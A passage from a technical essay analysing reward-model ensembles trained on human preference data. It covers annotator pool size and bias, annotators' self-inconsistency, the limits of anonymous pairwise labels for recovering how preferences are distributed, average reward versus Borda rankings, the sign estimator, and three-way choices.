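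Unlike an ensemble of reward functions, an autorater can give different verdicts depending on the order of the two responses. Untrained Qwen reached the same verdict in both orders only 50% of the time, compared with 90% after training on single labels. Reward functions score each response separately, so they cannot have this problem. An autorater could even predict that 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A, which is impossible if each person has a consistent ranking. It also doesn't provide separate reward functions for training language models with different viewpoints.

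Li and colleagues tested their models on human judgments from PandaLM, about 1,000 comparisons each judged by three experts. Gemma trained on single labels agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Three votes per pair are enough to correct the estimate of calibration error, but Li and colleagues report only measures based on the majority vote for this dataset.

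## What the bounds assume about the annotators

The calculations so far assume that each label comes from a new person, picked at random from the population whose preferences the developer wants to learn. In practice, a few dozen contractors may label a whole dataset. Collecting more pairs from them then brings the ensemble closer to their preferences, but doesn't reduce any difference between their preferences and the population's.

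### Where the proofs use each assumption

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each label comes from a random member of the target population | Splitting the sample error into calibration error plus C | Training fits the preferences of whoever did the labelling |
| Every pair gets new annotators | Treating the N entries as independent | The generalisation theorem covers only the pool of annotators |
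| Each person has fixed preferences | Sampling k annotators to build an ensemble | A person no longer corresponds to one reward function |
| Some available reward function orders responses as each person does | The same sampling step | The error may stay above 1/(4k), even for huge ensembles |
| Who judges a pair is unrelated to their views | Splitting the sample error, pair by pair | Shares are biased on the affected pairs |
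| New pairs have the same source of prompts and the same base model | Applying the result to new pairs | The theorem guarantees nothing about them |

If the labellers are not a random sample of the population, the observed share is no longer right on average. The middle term of the earlier decomposition, 2(p̂ − p^⋆)E(p^⋆ − p), is then nonzero. Because it contains p̂, it differs between ensembles, so the sample error can rank them wrongly. If 63% of the population but 75% of the labellers prefer a response, an ensemble that predicts 75% gets a lower sample error than one that correctly predicts 63%. Qiu's bound for choosing a single answer has the same weakness, because it assumes that each data point is a random person's answer on a random issue.

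The generalisation theorem doesn't require fixed preferences. We can redefine p^⋆ as the chance that a random person, asked on a random day, picks the first response, and the labels are still independent draws with that probability. The proof that 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough does require fixed preferences, but the result still holds under simple kinds of noise. Suppose each person has a settled preference and gives the opposite answer with probability e. The share choosing the first response then changes from p^⋆ to (1 − 2e)p^⋆ + e. An ensemble can match this by giving a total weight of 1 − 2e to functions that represent the population, and a weight of e each to some function and its exact reverse, which represent mistakes rather than anyone's views.

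No reward function can represent some preferences. A person might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is shorter. Every reward function gets at least one of these three answers wrong. If everyone had these preferences, the best ensemble of any size would predict that 67% of people give each answer when 100% do, a calibration error of 0.11. The generalisation theorem would still hold, but it would only show that the error on new pairs is also about 0.11.

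Annotators' views can be linked to the pairs they judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and then chose between two responses. People who ask about prayer are probably more religious than average. If 80% of them prefer a reply that affirms their faith, compared with 50% of the population, the labels on those prompts overstate the population's preference for such replies by 30 percentage points. A developer who cares only about the people who ask such questions may want the 80% figure, but the theorem defines p^⋆ as the share of the whole population.

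Requiring expertise also links annotators to the kinds of prompts they judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required software engineering experience for judging code and a relevant degree for judging science questions. In the general subset, 57% of annotators were in the United States and 17% in Britain. In the code subset, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. An ensemble trained on all the data would learn one population's preferences about code and another's about everything else.

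### Preferences that the base model's responses do not test

The last assumption is about the pairs, but it also determines which of the annotators' preferences the data can reveal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the base model almost never writes the religious reply, hardly any pairs will show who prefers it.

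Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among hand-picked responses that expressed different values, and found that choices varied widely within every country. They then sampled responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from one model included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

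An ensemble can have a low calibration error despite such a gap. If 1% of the base model's pairs contrast a religious reply with a secular one, being off by 50 percentage points on all of them adds only 0.0025 to the ensemble's calibration error. The gap matters once the developer trains new language models on the reward functions, because these models may write the kinds of responses that the base model rarely produced.

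Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to label pairs according to a chosen value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on the labels. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, close to chance. With deliberately varied responses, they did so in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The generalisation theorem as stated doesn't cover these varied pairs, because it assumes the two responses are independent. But its proof never uses that assumption, so the theorem still holds for them if the calibration error is averaged over pairs made in the same way.

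### A small pool leaves an error that more pairs cannot remove

Suppose m people, drawn at random once, supply all the labels. The following calculation is not in Halpern and colleagues' paper, but it repeats their argument for k reward functions with people in place of functions. With unlimited pairs and a rich enough class, the ensemble with the lowest sample error reproduces the pool's share exactly. Its expected squared distance from the population's share is then

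$$\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{m} \le \frac{1}{4m}$$

For m = 40 annotators drawn at random, the mean squared gap between the share of them who prefer an option and the population's share is at most about 0.006, which corresponds to a typical gap of up to eight percentage points. When every pair splits 63–37, the typical gap is 7.6 points. Collecting more labels from the same 40 people would not reduce this gap.

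Sampling can contribute more error than a pool of only 40 annotators. For eight reward functions, the sampling bound is 0.031, five times the bound for the pool. The pool matters more when a developer aims for an error of 0.01 or less, because it could account for most of the error allowed.

Reusing people also makes the data points dependent. If one of the 40 annotators dislikes bulleted lists, that taste affects the labels on hundreds of pairs, so the label on one pair helps predict the label on another. The proof relies on swapping single entries between the dataset and a hypothetical second one without changing the probabilities. That step fails here because the second dataset would come from a different 40 people, and swapping single entries would mix the two groups.

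The theorem holds again if we treat the pool as the population and choose the annotators for each pair at random from it. It then bounds the distance between the ensemble and the pool. The ensemble's typical gap to the real population is at most its gap to the pool plus the pool's gap to the population. If the ensemble is within ten points of the pool and the pool is eight points from the population, the ensemble could be as much as 18 points from the population.

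Testing on new pairs won't show how the annotators differ from the whole population if the same people label those pairs. The ensemble was trained on their preferences, so it will predict their answers well. Measuring the error for the whole population requires test labels from people who did not label the training data.

Whether a small pool causes error also depends on who counts as the population. In PersonalLLM, the largest dataset in Halpern and colleagues' experiments, ten reward models labelled every pair. The observed shares are exact if those ten are the whole population of interest. If they stand in for a wider range of users, the bound of 0.025 may not hold, because it assumes a random pool of ten and these models were not chosen at random.

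### How many people label real datasets

In most pools some people do far more work than others. If person j supplies a fraction w_j of the labels on any kind of pair, the expected error becomes

$$p^\star(1-p^\star)\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_m^2)$$

The pool then behaves like one with 1/(w₁² + … + w_m²) equally active members, which is its effective size.

Early projects relied on a few people. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions by searching the web, and the five most active provided around half of the data, counting both comparisons and demonstrations. Even if the top five split their half equally and the other 51 did the same, the pool had an effective size of only 18. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in the finished dataset,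 HH-RLHF. If the 80% share held there, the effective pool was at most 31 people.

Newer public datasets have much larger pools of annotators. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Each person made 65 comparisons on average, and the median was 67, so a small group does not seem to have made most of the comparisons. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, has 1,500 annotators, with a median of 19 comparisons each. Wang and colleagues had more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

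| Dataset | Annotators | Effective pool, at most | Typical gap on evenly split pairs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 18 | 12 points |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 31 | 9 points |
| InstructGPT | 40 | 40 | 8 points |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.3 points |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 3,603 | 0.8 points |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | about 6,400 | 6,400 | 0.6 points |

The last column covers only sampling error, treating each pool of annotators as a random sample of the population. This error is negligible for the larger pools, where the way the developer recruited annotators matters more.

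A dataset with many annotators in total can also have few for particular prompts. Specialists judged the code and science questions in HelpSteer3-Preference, so fewer than 6,400 people judged each of those categories. Even data collected to study disagreement reuses annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 responses from prescreened workers on the platform Prolific, who could take part in several sessions.

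### Biased recruitment

Suppose a fraction q of the pool would have to be replaced to make it match the population. Replacing that fraction can change any preference share by at most q, so an ensemble that learns the pool's shares perfectly has a calibration error of at most q². This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons.

Take a population with a 10% minority that is absent from the pool, so q = 0.1. On a pair where the whole minority prefers A and everyone else prefers B, the pool's share for A is 0% and the true share is 10%. If 53% of the majority group and 10% of the minority prefer A, the true share is

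$$0.9 \times 0.53 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.487$$

The pool suggests that most people prefer A, when most people prefer B. The gap is only 4.3 points, but it reverses the result.

In this example the calibration error cannot exceed 0.01, and it would usually be far lower because the two groups agree on many pairs. An ensemble can therefore meet a target of 0.01 even if none of its functions reflects the views of a tenth of the population. This gap can't be detected from the dataset, which has no labels from the people who were never asked.

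The actual bias is q times the difference in preferences between the people who are over-represented and those who are missing. MultiPref takes half of its labels from domain experts. If experts are 1% of a chat assistant's users, 49% of the pool would need replacing to match the users, so q is 0.49. If experts favour some response 20 points more often than other users do, the estimated share who prefer it would be off by about ten points.

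Developers often select annotators for reasons that may be related to the annotators' preferences. Anthropic invited experienced US workers from the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. It did not select for agreement, and these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how language model developers set values and collect data, reports that OpenAI chose its 40 contractors for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with the developers on sensitive content and on rankings of responses. Selecting for agreement removes some of the disagreement that a calibrated ensemble is supposed to learn.

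The contractors also differed from the public in other ways. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. For an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey were disproportionately white and American. That project produced the Reddit summaries used in Halpern and colleagues' experiments. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work, so outsiders cannot estimate q for those models.

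Filtering judgments after collection can also distort the shares. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If the judgments recorded only which response was better, this rule would turn every 3–2 vote into a unanimous one. They also dropped pairs on which those three still disagreed strongly, because they thought such tasks were too subjective or annotators had missed something. Both steps suit a developer who wants one reliable verdict, but they remove much of the information about disagreement and make the estimate of C from repeated labels too low.

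Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available strength of preference. Suppose 30% of people strongly prefer A, 33% slightly prefer A, 10% slightly prefer B and 27% strongly prefer B. Then 63% of all people prefer A, but 53% of those with strong preferences do.

### How often people contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that use an assistant's memories of them, provides the most direct measurement of consistency. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same response pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 68% of the time, where coin flips would give about 50%. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

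With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, and the true margin is wider because only ten people took part. Some of the changes may also be mild, since a switch to "about the same" would count as a failure to repeat the choice. Each pair contained two responses to a participant's own question, selected because they differed substantially, so the result may not apply to ordinary preference data.

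An error rate of 20% per answer would produce the same 68%, because both answers would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. A pair on which everyone has the same settled preference would then split 80–20 in the data, and a 90–10 pair would split 74–26. For the unanimous pair, an ensemble calibrated to these labels would assign a fifth of its weight to a minority that does not exist. Separating noise from lasting disagreement requires repeated answers from the same people.

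Ratings of single items show similar instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to near-identical items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they did so in 36% of cases, although the matching criterion was looser.

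They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such items. For the overall rate to be 20%, annotators with many repeated items must have been much more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They had selected the cases for large differences in ratings, so the 44 do not show how often people change their ratings of identical items.

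Ratings also depended on wording. On pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was related to their views, so it can do more harm than random error, which mainly pulls shares towards 50%. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, dropping inconsistent annotators to reduce noise would leave a stricter pool and can introduce the same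 bias as selective recruitment.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and gave stable answers when they saw the same pair again much later in reverse order. This suggests that inattention does not fully explain unstable preferences, although similarity may be easier to judge.

### Remedies from survey research

The standard protection against biased recruitment is stratified sampling, in which the developer decides in advance how many people to recruit from each group. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used it to compare 28 language models, recruiting 23,404 people through Prolific in 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics in Britain and the United States.

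Stratification reduces bias much more than it reduces chance error. Suppose a population has two equal groups, in which 80% and 46% prefer a response, so the overall share is 63%. Taking exactly 20 people from each group, rather than 40 at random from the whole population, reduces the typical gap between the pool's share and the population's only from 7.6 points to 7.1, because most of the variation is within the groups.

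Balancing a sample of annotators works only for the traits that the developer measures. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, which is one reason their method doesn't use predefined groups. A sample from Prolific may have the right mix of ages and political parties, but everyone in it has chosen to do paid tasks online.

Reweighting adjusts the labels after collection. It can't correct for a group with no members in the pool, and it is imprecise for a group with only a few. If a group is 10% of the population but only 20 people in a pool of 1,000, each of their labels gets a weight of 5, and everyone else's gets 0.92. The weighted pool has an effective size of about 750, so the overall estimate loses only a modest amount of precision. But the estimate for the group still depends on 20 people, and the typical gap between their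 preference share and the whole group's is up to 11 points.

Weights also loosen the bound in the generalisation theorem. They raise the largest possible loss on a single label from 1 to 5, and the uniform convergence theorem used in the proof multiplies both terms of τ by this maximum. Keeping τ the same then requires slightly more than 25 times as many pairs in the worst case.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows how hard it is to match a sample of annotators to a census. Prolific supplied British and US samples that matched simplified census figures, but not for combinations such as young Asian women. The researchers therefore built balanced samples afterwards by removing participants from over-represented combinations. The paper reports that white participants were still over-represented in the US sample. The balanced samples left out non-binary people and anyone who had withheld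 demographic details, because the census had no matching category.

A cap on labels per person keeps a few people from dominating the dataset. If WebGPT's 56 contractors had contributed equally, the typical gap on evenly split pairs would have been 6.7 points instead of 12. For a dataset of a million labels, a cap of 400 per person requires at least 2,500 people, which reduces the typical gap due to chance to one point. But every new annotator needs training, and a very low cap leaves too few answers per person to check their consistency. A cap also doesn't correct for the kinds of people missing from the annotator pool.

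Resampling by annotator makes the error bars more accurate but doesn't reduce the error. The analyst draws annotators at random from the dataset, with repeats, takes all the labels from each one drawn, and recalculates the result. The spread over thousands of repetitions shows how much the result depends on which annotators were in the pool. *PairPref* (2026) applied the same idea to pairs of related questions, resampling whole pairs 5,000 times because the answers within a pair are not independent.

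Treating repeated labels from the same person as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Suppose 40 people each label 250 pairs in which one response is shorter, and 63% of the population always prefers the shorter one while the rest always prefer the longer one. Treating the 10,000 labels as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the estimated share who prefer shorter responses. But each person gives the same answer every time, so there are only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is 7.6 points.

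This method requires a record of who gave each label, which HH-RLHF does not provide. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on dataset makers to release individual annotations, and notes that HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores but later added the individual annotations. Even with full records, the method is unreliable when five people supply half of the labels. It also cannot account for people who were never in the pool, so the error bar can be narrow even when the sample is badly biased.

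## What anonymous pairwise answers cannot reveal

Even if the annotators are a perfect random sample and the developer knows every preference share exactly, very different populations can produce the same shares, and the developer can never distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind.

### Three responses, six rankings

Populations with different preferences can give the same pairwise shares, as in the earlier example with two near-copies of one answer. The same happens if half of the people rank three responses A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. Each response is then preferred by half of the people in every pair, as it would be if all six rankings were equally common.

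| | One ranking and its reverse | All six rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share on every pair | 50% | 50% |
| People whose favourite is A | 50% | 33% |
| People whose favourite is B | 0% | 33% |
| People whose favourite is C | 50% | 33% |

Many other populations split evenly on every pair. With three responses, this happens exactly when each ranking is as common as its reverse. Half of the people who don't rank B in the middle must therefore rank it first, so the share who rank B first can be anything from 0 to 50%.

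This ambiguity grows quickly with the number of responses. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so the proportions of those rankings contain five free numbers, but there are only three pairwise shares. With ten responses, the proportions contain 3,628,799 free numbers, and there are only 45 pairwise shares.

The pairwise shares still limit how many people can have a given option as their favourite. If 63% of people prefer A to B, 63% prefer A to C, and B and C split evenly, then between 26% and 63% of people like A best. If both of A's shares are 95%, the range is only 90–95%. The range is therefore narrow when people nearly agree and much wider when they don't. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses such limits to infer which population distributions are compatible with the pairwise data, and then trains a model to serve groups in proportion to their size.

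Anything that depends only on the share of people who prefer each option in a pair can still be estimated from anonymous pairwise answers. This includes the majority's choice on each pair, the Borda ranking and the disagreement score of a reward function. The answers can't determine the proportions of different types of people or the first-choice shares, except for the limits above.

### Opposed preferences cancel out

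*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that restricting preferences to linear reward functions does not remove the ambiguity. In the paper's model, each person has a list of coefficients β and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry noise. Each person answers one question anonymously.

Suppose half of the population has coefficients β and the other half has −β. If v is the difference between the embeddings of two responses, and σ is the logistic function, the share preferring the first response is

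$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta\cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot v) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The result is the same for every β. A population bitterly divided over politeness gives the same data as one mildly divided over length, or one in which everybody flips a coin.

Populations split evenly between β and −β look alike even when their values of β differ. The paper describes the two indistinguishable distributions as "β vs. −β", which is slightly misleading because a population in which everyone has β can be distinguished from one in which everyone has −β.

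No sample size is enough to tell the two populations apart, because every possible dataset is equally likely under both. Any method therefore gives each answer equally often for both populations. A method that correctly identifies the first population 90% of the time can correctly identify the second at most 10% of the time.

Adding prompts doesn't help, because the opposed groups cancel out on every pair. Adding annotators to each pair doesn't help either if they are different, anonymous people, because their votes depend only on the preference share. A developer can use several labels per pair to estimate the constant C, but not to learn why the population is split.

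The proof shows only that some populations are hidden, but that is enough to rule out a method that always works. The same cancellation can hide part of a population. If 40% of people have coefficients β and the other 60% are evenly divided between γ and −γ, the data look as though that 60% were flipping coins.

Chidambaram and colleagues also studied the problem with simulated users, each of whom had one of three personalities and made one comparison. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. Their algorithm trained several language models, and the best model for each of these two personalities predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly. Models trained when each user's personality was known reached 76% and 77%.

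### Lasting disagreement, chance and hidden indifference

Even for a single pair, we can't tell from the split what kind of disagreement produced it, as the 63% pair showed. Saravanan and colleagues work out the full range of possibilities.

They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. If we could ask one person the same question many times, their answers would have some average m, and they would have no preference some fraction a of the time. Three numbers then describe the population:

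- μ is the average of m over all people. It measures which way the population leans.
- τ is the variance of m between people. It measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the average of a. It measures how often people have no preference.

The form forces everyone to choose, and people with no preference flip a fair coin. The share choosing A is then (1 + μ)/2, so the data reveal μ. For a given μ, the other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

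$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

These limits hold because someone who has no preference a fraction a of the time has an average m between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Averaging over people gives the limit on α. Because m² is never larger than |m|, the average of m² is at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ.

Every point within the limits is possible. If everyone is alike, τ is zero. It is largest when a fraction α never has a preference and everyone else always gives the same answer. Mixing these two constructions produces all the values in between.

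For a 50–50 split, μ is zero and the possible values form a triangle with these corners:

| Population | No preference (α) | Lasting disagreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random each time | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody has a preference | 1 | 0 |

For a 63–37 split, α can be as high as 0.74 and τ as high as 0.93, though not both at once.

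Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations choose each option in the same proportions, any test based on anonymous forced choices is wrong at least half the time in one of them. In their simulations, a rule used these answers to choose between averaging out the noise, personalising and asking again. With 512 answers per pair, it did about as well as guessing.

It is optimistic to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 20% of people have no preference and always tick the response on the left, while the rest are evenly divided. The left response then gets 60% of the votes, which looks like a preference for it that the population doesn't have. Randomising the order of the responses would fix this bias, but not a habit of picking the longer response when in doubt.

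A high τ doesn't prove that people's values conflict. Saravanan and colleagues point out that people may differ consistently because they understood the task differently. Likewise, "no preference" could mean that the responses are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that the person refuses to judge.

### Average reward

The share of people who prefer one option to another doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. A developer who needs a single model for everyone might therefore prefer to maximise average reward, so that a strong objection from a few people can outweigh a slight preference among many.

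*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two responses, here called X and Y. For 90% of people, X has a reward of 0.5 and Y has a reward of 1. The other 10% find Y offensive, and for them X has a reward of 0.5 and Y has a reward of −10. X therefore has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with −0.1 for Y.

With Bradley–Terry noise, however, 56% of the labels favour Y. The share would also be 56% if everyone preferred Y by a reward gap of 0.24, and Y would then be better on average. With only two responses, this share is all we can learn from unlimited data, so no method can correctly identify which response is better on average in both populations.

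How strongly someone objects to a response barely affects the vote total, because each person has only one vote. Someone with a reward gap of 3 between two responses already picks the one they prefer 95% of the time, and increasing the gap to 10.5 only raises this to almost 100%.

Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result that holds for any continuous link between reward gaps and choices. In their simplest argument, they multiply the rewards of one person in every thousand by a thousand and make everyone else indifferent. The average rewards stay the same, but almost every label is now a coin flip.

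If the average reward gap between two responses was 1 in the original population, the diluted population splits about 50.05% to 49.95% between them. Identifying the majority with 95% confidence then takes 2.7 million labels. Further dilution raises this number without limit, so no sample size that depends only on the average rewards can be enough to rank the responses better than chance.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss over the labels, cannot reliably recover the variance of the reward gap between people from anonymous data. This variance would at least indicate how far the shares might mislead.

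Standard training returns the Borda ranking, not the ranking by average reward, and the Borda ranking depends on the other responses in the dataset. Suppose people are choosing between summaries. One third strongly prefer long ones, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. With the rewards that Shirali and colleagues chose, long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward at 1.33, while medium ones get 1. Yet medium summaries come first in the Borda ranking because they beat each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%.

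They also estimated rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Even with unlimited data, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. It would not affect the ranking by average reward.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much average reward a method must lose in the worst case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and s measures how sharply people's choices follow them. When s is large, the best possible guarantee is that the optimal average reward is at most about s/2 times the average reward achieved, or roughly five times for s = 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in pairwise votes, attains this guarantee.

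Average reward is also a debatable target. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large reward gap means only that a person chooses consistently, so someone who always picks the shorter answer counts as having a strong preference even if they don't care much about length. Additional data could help somewhat. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that, under a standard model of decision times, recording how long people take to answer can make the average preference identifiable.

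### What the sign estimator can recover

An assumption about the population can replace additional data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every person who favours A over B by two points more than average, another favours A by two points less than average.

If A and B have the same average reward, the vote splits 50–50 by symmetry. Raising A's reward by the same amount for everyone then gives A a majority. So the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward, and the developer can learn the ranking from majorities alone.

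The sign estimator does this by choosing the reward function that agrees with the most labels. Standard training instead fits a logistic curve, which gives too little weight to people with strong preferences and so can produce the wrong ranking even when the population is symmetric.

With unlimited data, the sign estimator ranks responses by average reward if the class of reward functions includes the average one. For linear reward functions, it recovers the direction of the average coefficient vector but not its size. Recovering the direction also requires pairs with small embedding differences in every direction.

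The paper assumes that the rewards for each response are symmetric, but its proof needs the stronger condition that the gap between two responses' rewards is symmetric. Suppose A and B have the same average reward, and three equally common types of people have rewards for A and B that differ from that average by (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Each response's rewards are symmetric, yet only 47% of people choose A. This problem does not arise when the coefficients of a linear reward function follow a normal distribution, a common assumption in economics.

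Symmetry is a strict condition that a population of two groups of different sizes never satisfies, although the majority's choice may still have the higher average reward. In the example of the offensive response, the sign estimator would select Y because of the 56% majority.

For linear functions, near-ties offer another route that doesn't need symmetry. If two responses differ only slightly, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the share preferring the first is close to

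$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar\beta\cdot v$$

where β̄ is the average of everyone's coefficients. Unlimited near-ties would therefore reveal β̄, if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But an average gap of 0.01 moves the share by only a quarter of a percentage point, and it takes about 108,000 labels to tell with 95% confidence which response is ahead. The stronger some people's preferences are, the closer the pairs have to be, so the number of labels still has no upper limit.

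Aouad and colleagues prove that, under symmetry and some further conditions on the data, the error in the estimated direction falls at the rate N^(−1/3), where N is the number of labels and each pair gets one label. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. Finding the function that agrees with the most labels is computationally hard in general, so in practice they use a smooth approximation to the number of agreements.

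*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a real person's survey answers, and judged 43,834 pairs of responses. Compared with standard training, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average coefficients from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the true average ranking from about 12% of pairs to 8%. The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumptions. But the simulated people's preferences differed by only about ten percentage points on average, and real populations may be more divided. The paper's 2026 conference version reports that the method also predicts preferences in real human feedback better than standard training does.

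Even when the sign estimator works perfectly, it returns one ranking for everyone. That ranking doesn't show how many people disagree with it or what they would prefer instead.

### Whether any calibrated ensemble will do

Because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same shares, Halpern and colleagues accept any ensemble that matches them.

A perfectly calibrated ensemble is enough for any use that depends only on pairs, because all such ensembles agree on how many people prefer one response to another, which response the majority prefers and which pairs are the most divisive.

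It does not work for generating responses. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. A service answers each request with a model picked at random from the ensemble, as Halpern and colleagues propose, and each model always produces its highest-scoring response. The following ensembles all have a calibration error of zero.

| Reward functions, equally weighted | Output A | Output B | Output C |
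|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C and C > B > A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B > A > C and C > A > B | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All six rankings | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Users of the service would notice the difference. Suppose half of them rank A over B over C and the other half rank the responses in reverse. The ensemble with those two rankings gives a random user their favourite response 50% of the time, compared with 25% for the ensemble that never produces A. If users could choose which model answers, everyone would get their favourite from the first ensemble, but only half would from the second.

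A preference for small ensembles does not determine which one is chosen, since two of these ensembles have only two functions each. The data don't determine it either, so the choice depends on details of the training procedure, such as its starting point. The binary-digit ensemble, whose functions represent nobody's views, is a more extreme case.

In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. This makes the outputs less extreme, but it also makes them depend on the sizes of the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that the best model under such a penalty produces a response with probability proportional to

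$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of producing y, r(y) is the response's score, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and λ is 1. If the two functions in the first row of the table give scores of 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, the service outputs B 24% of the time instead of never. If they give scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, it outputs B 44% of the time. The rankings and weights are the same in both cases, so two ensembles with exactly the right distribution of rankings can still lead to different outputs.

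Other methods face the same ambiguity if they use the same data. When a method sorts anonymous single answers into groups, different populations can fit those answers equally well, and the method's assumptions determine which one it returns. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble should ideally match people's first choices in larger sets, and that this would require richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best of several responses.

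## Recovering the distribution from rankings or repeated answers

Anonymous answers to single pairs cannot show how preferences divide a population, but richer data can. A developer could let people choose among three responses, ask the same person twice, add a "no preference" button, or record who gave each answer. Each option adds information, usually under assumptions about how people choose, and the number of answers required varies widely.

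### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest showing each anonymous person three responses and recording the favourite. As in their model for pairs, each person has a list of coefficients β, and a response's score is β times the response's embedding. The chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its score.

To see why a third option helps, suppose that half of the people score response A z points above two other responses, B and C, and the other half score it z points below them. Everyone scores B and C equally. In a pair, A always gets 50% of the votes, whatever z is. Among all three, A's share is

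$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+2} + \frac{e^{-z}}{e^{-z}+2}\right)$$

A is picked 33.3% of the time if z is 0, 36.6% if z is 1 and 42.5% if z is 2. An indifferent person picks A a third of the time. Strong support can raise that chance by 67 percentage points, but strong opposition can lower it by only 33, so a divisive response gains votes. When people choose between only two responses, support and opposition can each move the chance by 50 points, and they cancel out.

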